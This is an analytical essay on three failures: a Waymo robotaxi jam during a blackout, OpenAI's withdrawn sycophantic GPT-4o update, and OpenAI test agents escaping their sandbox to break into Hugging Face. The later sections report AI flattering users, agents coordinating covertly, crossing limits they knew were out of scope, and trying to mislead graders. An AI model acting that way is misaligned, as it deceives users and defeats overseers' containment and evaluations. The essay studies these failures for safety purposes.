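Let *T* be the number of minutes a car drives before it asks for help, and *W* the number of cars standing still. On an ordinary day, each moving car asks for help once an hour, so *T* is 60. The fleet then sends about 17 requests a minute, the staff have time to spare, and *W* is close to zero.

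Now suppose that dark signals make each moving car ask every 16 minutes. If all 1,000 were moving, they would send 62.5 requests a minute, which is 12.5 more than the staff can clear. The extra cars join a queue. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as the queue grows, until it matches what the staff can clear:

(1,000 − *W*) / 16 = 50

This gives *W* = 200. The staff clear 50 cars a minute, so a car that joins the end of a queue of 200 waits four minutes.

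| A moving car asks every | Requests a minute if all cars moved | Cars standing still | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 16 minutes | 62.5 | 200 | 4 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 125 | 600 | 12 minutes |

Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, each moving car sends a request every *T* minutes on average, and staff clear *c* requests a minute. The number of cars standing still settles at *N* − *cT* whenever that is above zero. In this example, a lasting queue forms once each moving car sends a request more often than every 20 minutes. Requests can therefore triple from their ordinary rate with little visible effect, but a further 25% increase, to one every 16 minutes, eventually leaves 200 cars waiting. About 120 cars are waiting after the first 15 minutes at that rate.

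Testing one car would not reveal the queue, because a single car that requests a check every eight minutes gets an answer at once, however often engineers repeat the test. Even 300 such cars get immediate answers, because together they send fewer than 38 requests a minute. The queue appears only when the fleet exceeds 400 cars, which fits Waymo's experience that the checks worked in smaller outages.

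The real queue was probably less orderly. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each request separately. Blocked cars may also send further requests, whereas a waiting car in the illustration sends none.

### What Waymo changed

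According to the formula, a company can shorten the queue by reducing the number of requests, taking cars off the road or clearing requests faster. These options resemble the remedies that Ashby's law of requisite variety suggests.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests cars send to staff. It can now tell cars that a region has a blackout, so they can cross dark signals with fewer checks. In the illustration, increasing the time between requests from 8 to 16 minutes cuts the number of stationary cars from 600 to 200. Dropping checks could lead to crashes that staff would have prevented, but Waymo has not published how often staff told a car not to cross.

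The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner, which could include parking cars. If each car sends a request every eight minutes, removing 600 of the 1,000 cars would end the queue, but they have to get off the road first. On 20 December, the city received the most reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service.

Adding staff would also work. A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes a proposal, SB 1246, to require at least one remote worker for every three taxis. Under that rule, the fleet in the illustration would need 334 people instead of 25, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the American road safety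 regulator, suggested requiring backup staff for catastrophic failures.

### One cause in every car

The cars all responded to dark signals in the same way, which made this a *common-cause failure*, like two safeguards failing because they share a power supply. If 1,000 cars each send a help request once an hour for unrelated reasons, the number of requests in a minute averages 17 and typically varies by about four. Fifty requests in a minute would exceed the average by eight times that variation, so a planner could reasonably conclude that the staff would never fall behind. If requests are unrelated, a larger fleet is also more predictable, because individual differences average out.

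The calculation fails when one event leads every car to request help for the same reason. Human drivers also got stuck in the power cut, and Waymo attributes most of the city's gridlock to the unlit traffic signals. But human drivers vary in how boldly they cross a dark junction and don't have to wait for a call centre, while cars that run the same software tend to hesitate in the same situations.

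Firefighters and police had a hotline for getting stopped cars moved. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to that hotline. The hotline was therefore slow when the city most needed it.

One advantage of shared software is that a single update can correct every car after an accident, whereas a city can't retrain all its human drivers in a week.

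### Perrow's two axes

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is one way to judge whether such a failure was avoidable. He developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open while a control room light suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening.

One of his axes is *interactive complexity*. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a *linear* system, the sequence is familiar and faults are easy to trace. The other axis is *coupling*. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack or room for substitutes. A loosely coupled system gives people time to improvise.

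| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex | University | Nuclear plant |

Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. In a complex system, people on the spot need the freedom to work out what is going wrong, but tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan immediately, as rehearsed. He thought no organisation could fully meet both needs.

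The place of Waymo's fleet in this table changes with how tightly its cars are coupled. On an ordinary day the coupling is loose, because a car waiting in one district has almost no effect on a car in another. It tightens once the staff fall behind, because each new request then delays all the cars behind it in the queue, and stopped cars delay one another on the street. That evening the coupling tightened within an hour or so. It was still looser than in a reactor, because a car can usually stop without hurting anyone and the company could have parked much of the fleet during the afternoon.

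The fleet was also only moderately complex. The links between the request queue, the hotline and the blocked streets may have surprised Waymo, but a long queue for too few staff is a familiar problem in service businesses.

### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers began with organisations that seem to contradict Perrow, because they run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric, the company whose substation caught fire in 2025. They called these *high-reliability organisations*.

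Rank normally decides who gives orders on an aircraft carrier, but when aircraft are landing, authority passes to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Even a junior sailor can halt operations after noticing a danger. The researchers saw this switch as an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, added that a shared culture lets people act independently but consistently. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described habits that such organisations share, such as treating small failures as warnings and deferring to expertise.

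The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a promising case for the high-reliability school because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

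Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better, though he did not think it proved either theory. His comparison also helps with San Francisco.

| Question | High-reliability school | Perrow | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do backups make a system safer? | Yes, overlapping checks catch errors | Often not, because they add complexity | The confirmation check caused the queue, and the hotline failed with it |
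| Can people combine central rules with local initiative? | Yes, through training and culture | Not fully | First responders moved some cars themselves, but most had to wait for Waymo |
| Do organisations learn from small failures? | Yes, if they look for them | Poorly, because of blame and secrecy | An earlier hotline failure did not prevent this one |

During the earlier failure, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The kind of organisation Weick describes would have treated this as a warning about larger emergencies.

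### Leveson's objection to both schools

In a 2009 paper, Leveson and three colleagues rejected Perrow's pessimism, arguing that complexity and coupling are partly design choices, so engineers can reduce them or control the hazards they create. They also argued that the high-reliability school had not refuted Perrow, because some of its examples were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far apart so that one pilot's mistake does not immediately cause a collision.

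In *Safety-III*, Leveson adds that the high-reliability school identifies its organisations by their low accident rates, which doesn't show that they follow the theory's principles or that the principles keep them safe. She says that organisations following these principles "religiously" have had some of the worst recent accidents, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. These examples are weaker than her argument about definitions, because a defender of Weick could say that BP, which ran the refinery and leased the drilling rig, had not followed his principles at all. A panel that reviewed BP's American refineries after the explosion found that the company had neglected the safety of its industrial processes.

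Her view that designers can loosen coupling applies directly to the San Francisco case. Smith has argued for several years that stopping in an active traffic lane should not count as a *minimal risk condition*, the safe state that a driverless car must reach when it cannot continue. A car that pulled over to wait for an answer would still be late, but it would be less likely to block an ambulance. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a phone connection, and blamed regulators for requiring that connection.

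### Unavoidable or foreseeable?

Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge". The city replied that widespread outages and earthquakes will certainly happen, whatever companies call them. Most accidents look foreseeable in hindsight, so warnings from before the event are better evidence of whether this one was. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies that affect automated transport. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had also called for plans that covered overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and obstructing traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. It also quotes Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University,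 who described the event as an "operational management failure".

On this evidence, the jam was mainly a foreseeable shortage of capacity. Planners only had to notice that one blackout could make hundreds of cars request help at once; they did not need to predict which junctions would jam. The shortage was still an emergent property, but planners could easily have calculated it. Perrow would probably not have called it a "normal accident", a term he reserved for several failures that interact in ways nobody expected.

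Later events are a reason to treat the problem as broader than one missing calculation, since telling cars about a blackout does not prepare them for crowds or floods. State rules approved in April 2026 require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). That July, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's Independence Day celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November, Waymo paused its service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

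Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. That proof would include the three quantities in the queue formula, measured for the worst hour that planners can reasonably imagine: how many cars are on the road, how often each one sends a request for help, and how many requests the staff can clear. Waymo has published its worldwide numbers of cars and staff. But SFCTA reports that at the March hearing the company would not tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

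## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025 because of a fault in the model itself that OpenAI's training had introduced. The company's two published accounts of what went wrong show how an organisation can shape a model, from the choice of training signals to the decision to release it.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, its most widely used model at the time, on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how the new version fawned on users even where nothing called for agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this behaviour, *sycophancy*, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that something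 was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Useful changes that combined badly

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a general model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal has.

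The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

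Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, training favours the flattering answer when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w*, the weight on ratings, is above one third. A change that shifts a fifth of the weight to ratings still leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66, so an engineer who tested either of two such changes alone would find nothing wrong. Together, the two changes shift two fifths of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

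OpenAI did test the combined model as well, in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
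| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The update had good results, and OpenAI released it despite some testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

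### The ratings loop

User ratings helped to train the model and also helped OpenAI to judge it. Together, these two uses can form a loop:

1. Users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.
2. Training rewards those answers, so the model agrees more often.
3. In a trial, users rate the new version more highly or use it more.
4. Managers take the figures as evidence of improvement and release it.
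5. More people rate the agreeable version, and their ratings help to train the next one.

A trial that uses the same ratings as training can show that the model has become better at winning approval, but not that approval was the right target. Developers' checks of the crime-prediction model discussed earlier had the same weakness, because they used records that the model's recommendations had influenced.

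OpenAI's accounts support at most one cycle of this loop, because the rating signal was new in this update and the company withdrew the model within days. OpenAI also does not say how much ratings or usage rose in the trial.

Users in the trial liked a version that the company found unacceptable two days after its full release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month. Averages also hide rare harm. If the update led one user in 100,000 into a serious mistake, a trial with 10,000 people would probably include no such case, but ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would include 5,000. Both explanations for this difference are plausible, but OpenAI does not say exactly what alerted it that weekend. User feedback had helped to cause the fault, but it was also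 among the signals the company was monitoring, so it helped with the correction too.

### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how an organisation can move towards an accident while its members do their jobs sensibly. He pictures work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures favour variations that lead towards the safety boundary, so work gradually drifts towards it.

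Having several safeguards can hide the drift, because if someone neglects one, the others still work and nothing visible happens. How close one person is to the boundary therefore depends on what people in other departments have neglected. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions about extra equipment, overloaded lorries, passenger numbers, docking and the timetable. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could easily see how their decisions combined.

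Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up, and he thinks safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it, and warns that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The warning fits OpenAI's case well. The main reward signal was a safeguard against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, so nobody could see that the safeguard had weakened.

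The rest of his account fits less well. Drift takes many steps, whereas OpenAI describes a single update and does not mention deadlines, budgets or competitors. Those pressures may have existed, and user ratings are presumably cheaper than expert judgement, but the company's explanations don't show that either affected the decision. OpenAI had released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since May 2024, and sycophancy scores for all of them would show whether sycophancy rose gradually or suddenly.

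Rasmussen's picture fits the training process better than it fits the company. Reinforcement learning also tries variations and moves towards those that score better, and it can cross any boundary that the reward signals do not mark. Unlike a worker, who can stop on noticing danger, a training algorithm responds only to the score.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. The evening before, engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, had objected to launching in the cold. A presidential commission portrayed NASA's managers as knowingly taking a risk to stay on schedule.

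The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same view, but changed her mind after studying NASA's own records. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that the supposed rule violations she examined had followed NASA's rules. For example, a manager had "waived" a launch constraint before every flight in the months before the accident, and the commission thought he had ignored a ban. At NASA, however, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver recorded that the review had taken place and justified an exception. Vaughan concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

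Vaughan calls the process behind the Challenger launch the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design was not supposed to allow. They first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that decision became a precedent for accepting further damage. Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the launch had agreed to these earlier decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's record of past damage to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation.

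Vaughan gives three reasons why this continued for years. Repeated decisions created a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Both NASA and the engineering profession regarded compromises between safety, cost and schedule as normal. The agency's structure also hid how serious the problem was, because day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, disliked her explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

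OpenAI resembles NASA in one of these respects, because its research on emotional reliance had not reached the people deciding on releases. There is less evidence that OpenAI had normalised sycophancy. Staff would have had to notice sycophancy in earlier versions, judge it acceptable and use that judgement to justify accepting more of it. They had discussed the risk, but OpenAI describes no such series of decisions. The lack of a test for sycophancy may have been an oversight.

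### A worry without a number

The two cases are more alike in what happened to people who could not prove their concern was justified. A chief engineer on the booster project told Vaughan that a redesign took money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to demonstrate a technical fault that made flying unsafe.

The shuttle engineers lacked proof partly because of NASA's earlier decisions. In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and hot gas eroded the first O-ring and reached the second. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers realised they needed data on the effects of cold. They gave this work low priority because the damage was no worse than what they had already accepted, and they expected such cold to be rare in Florida. On the eve of the Challenger launch, they still had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion.

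In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, one engineer recalls that NASA asked him several times that evening to quantify his concerns. He replied that he could not, because he had already presented all his data, which included the hardness of the O-rings at different temperatures and the amount of gas that had leaked on earlier flights. But one of the worst leaks had occurred at about the highest launch temperature, according to Allan McDonald of Thiokol's testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. NASA called the temperature data inconclusive. McDonald agreed that they were not totally conclusive, but said that some pointed in the wrong direction and that the planned launch was far outside previous experience. Inconclusive data gave NASA little reason to expect a safe flight in those conditions.

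OpenAI similarly gave more weight to figures from the trial than to the testers' impression, because nobody had a test that could quantify that impression. But the shuttle engineers had identified a particular part and condition, and had argued against the launch. OpenAI's testers were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI does not say that any of them asked for a delay.

Hindsight can also make such warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan points out that the commission heard from the seven working engineers who had opposed the Challenger launch, but from none of those who had favoured it. OpenAI wrote its longer account within a week of withdrawing the update, when it knew that the uneasy testers had been right. OpenAI does not say in that account how often testers feel uneasy about updates that cause no trouble.

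Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings would be right. A company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose many good ones, but it could delay each by a few days and build a test for whatever concerned them. OpenAI describes its choice as between releasing the update and withholding it. It could also have delayed the update briefly to measure the problem, just as NASA could have tested O-rings in the cold during 1985.

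### Was it only a missing test?

A simpler reading is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and needed to add one. The programmer Simon Willison came close to this view when he compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug" (Willison (2025)). Software companies routinely investigate a failure, add a check for it and move on. This reading has considerable support, because the fault was in the trained model and a good sycophancy test would probably have detected it without any change to the organisation.

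But detecting a fault does not stop a release unless someone acts on the result. OpenAI already measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but says it had used those measurements more to track progress than to block launches. If it had also measured sycophancy and used the score the same way, managers might still have given more weight to the good trial results.

A test for one fault also won't catch other faults that nobody tests for. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, but NASA had never tested what it would do to the wing's leading edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same gradual acceptance of damage as before the Challenger accident. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing that finding,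 so it is not independent support for her theory. The lack of testing is a fact whether or not her theory is right. The next section covers the break-in of July 2026, which also involved missed warnings at OpenAI.

Besides adding sycophancy tests, OpenAI said it would treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the trial figures looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

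Kroll and colleagues argue that letting people object is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument again each time. OpenAI's promise to block launches partly meets this condition, but it leaves open how serious a concern must be and who judges it. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had little effect when their colleagues saw the dissent as a formality.

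Another remedy could work against these. In its first account, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several personalities and shape their conversations through real-time feedback. People who like agreement could use these features to get more of it. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which might counteract this if the company can measure it well.

Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, the one before it or any later model, so they do not show how large the fault was or whether the remedies worked. Finding out would require running the same test on the withdrawn version and on models released later in 2025 and in 2026, using both single answers and long conversations. Testing other companies' models too would help to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the training method. If companies with very different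 release procedures produced equally flattering models, the likelier cause would be training on human approval. Low scores for OpenAI's later models would show that it had fixed this fault. To show that its decisions had changed too, OpenAI would have to publish how often since May 2025 testers have objected to an update that had good test results, and how often it then delayed the launch.

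## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

A little over a year after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, its staff again saw warning signs but did not act in time. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's arrangements and its training of the main model involved both explain much of what happened.

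The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment intended to keep agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The sandbox failed to contain the agents, and OpenAI reported in August 2026 that they had run code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

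### Who knew what

Agents at OpenAI could install software from an internal package store. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and began leaving their own. Over the next two months, different people at OpenAI saw parts of the activity that followed.

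| Date | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents are using the store as a message board | An internal team sees an agent doing this, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The store has crashed under heavy use by agents | Responders discover that someone has gained administrator control of it, and take it offline |
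| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | The leaders responsible for incident response are unaware of the message board or its significance |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert concerns OpenAI's own systems | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and start stopping the runs, but see no link to Hugging Face |
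| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably responsible |

After the crash, responders repaired the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. Agents had set up a new board by the day after evaluations resumed. OpenAI's responders learned of the link to Hugging Face only when they found stolen passwords and keys among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and one of OpenAI's addresses appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

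### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, the sociologist who wrote *Man-Made Disasters*, called the time before such an event the *incubation period*. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters. In each case, events that contradicted people's beliefs about the hazards built up while nobody noticed them or understood what they meant. A precipitating event then brought the disaster on.

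*Barry Turner*, a retrospective of Turner's work, lists the reasons he gave for this. Beliefs may be too rigid, information may be hard to handle in a complicated situation, rules may be out of date, or people may be reluctant to fear the worst. A smaller problem can also act as a "decoy" that hides a bigger one. Howd (2018), in *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, quotes Turner on situations in which several parties deal with one problem but cannot all get the same information about it.

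The events of early July fit this well. The team that saw the board in May, the responders to the June alert and the people who repaired the store each had part of the evidence. Combined, this evidence would have shown that agents in separate runs were communicating, had already reached the internet and had taken control of a service they shared. The crashed store looks like one of Turner's decoys, because both the fault and its repair were well defined. Fixing it addressed the weaknesses the agents had used, but not their tendency to look for others.

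The June alert fits Turner's idea of an incubation period less well, because he limited that period to events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. He thought an incident caused only by a poor response to a recognised warning was more likely to be an ordinary accident. The responders in June had identified both the evaluation and the message board, so they were not short of information. *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* distinguishes between warnings that people misread because they seem consistent with what the organisation believes, warnings that people notice without acting, and cases where nobody has the whole picture. The June alert could belong to either of the first two categories. Signs of an attack might have looked normal in a test where agents are supposed to attack software, but OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the run continue.

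The process was also much faster than in Turner's cases, which had incubated for years. The break-in came 60 days after the first note and four days after the evaluations restarted. An organisation that reviews its warnings monthly or quarterly could miss an entire incubation period this short.

Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have led to an earlier response but, as with the testers' unease about GPT-4o, it does not say how many similar warnings were false alarms. The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to criticise, because by then the company knew that agents in an evaluation had taken over part of its infrastructure.

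### What the agents did together

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone, but about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

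Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. They adopted names, asked each other questions, set up mailboxes and divided up the work. While it was active, one agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with it. Before changing something they shared, agents could announce a "hold" or ask whether anyone objected. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

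The agents often coordinated poorly. One proposed a risky step and promised to wait for objections, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and several confidently predicted events that never happened. Most of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks, which may be why they could follow messages that seem to have too little information for anyone else to understand.

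Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some results that no agent could have reached alone. This was partly because some agents ran experiments that risked their own task in order to learn something for the others. Certain facts about the grading became available only after an agent's run had ended, too late for that agent to use them. Sharing a board gave agents a reason to look for such facts, which a lone agent did not have. Tests of single agents would have missed these results. However, the group did not achieve its main aim during this period, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted.

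The investigators' account rests on unusually good evidence, but the investigation had important limits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how good the safeguards were and how OpenAI responded. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

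Wijk and colleagues needed AI models because many transcripts were too long for people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, did much of the reading. The researchers caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages come largely from searches for text patterns, so they are more reliable than the conclusions about why the agents acted as they did.

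### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked. In their reasoning, the agents expected the grader to check not only their answers but how they had obtained them, and many had already concluded that they could not solve the task honestly. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. In Leveson's terms, the agents had a wrong process model, and they broke in largely to get past a safeguard that did not exist.

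The evidence is consistent with both accounts. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, but the two were often hard to separate and nobody checked the classifications in detail. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were after test materials such as reference solutions.

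The difference affects the remedy because keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents looking for answers, but not against agents trying to learn how a grader will judge them. Both reports found that agents tried to mislead automated graders, and found little sign that they tried to deceive people.

### Blaming the system or the model

Most of the main findings can support either explanation.

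| Finding | As evidence about the system | As evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board | OpenAI gave agents tasks with no honest solution | The model kept going when it could have reported failure |
| The production harness greatly reduces attacks on infrastructure | OpenAI had removed an effective safeguard | The tendency was there once the safeguard was gone |
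| Agents wrote that the attack was out of scope | Nothing stopped them when they went ahead | They recognised a limit and crossed it |
| Training had rewarded cheating | OpenAI built the flawed tasks and rewards | The model carried the habit into new tasks |

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. OpenAI has never seen a model produce a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there (93/198 divided by 7/700). Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is more than 22%, but a model can sometimes produce a correct answer by an unintended route.

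The shared store also mattered because it connected runs that OpenAI treated as separate, so one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 on the board were probably no more than 6% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

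### What the hundredfold drop shows

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and instructions that customers get. If a model behaves so differently in two harnesses, its behaviour in one is a poor measure of how dangerous it will be in the other. Of the evidence from this incident, this result best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of the model alone.

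But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the harness for Codex, its coding product, in another. It does not give the rate before or after the drop, the number of runs or the models tested, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, the figure does not show which caused the drop. Agents in ExploitGym had already been told to use only the intended weakness, so stating the rules alone was not enough.

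A large relative drop can still leave a serious risk when many agents run at once. If 20,000 agents each had a 5% chance of attacking outside systems, an average of 1,000 would do so. A hundredfold drop would reduce each agent's chance to 0.05% and the average to 10. If the agents acted independently, the chance that none of them attacked would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. On a shared board, the first one to succeed could tell the rest. The 5% is invented, and OpenAI would need to publish the actual rates for readers to judge the remaining risk.

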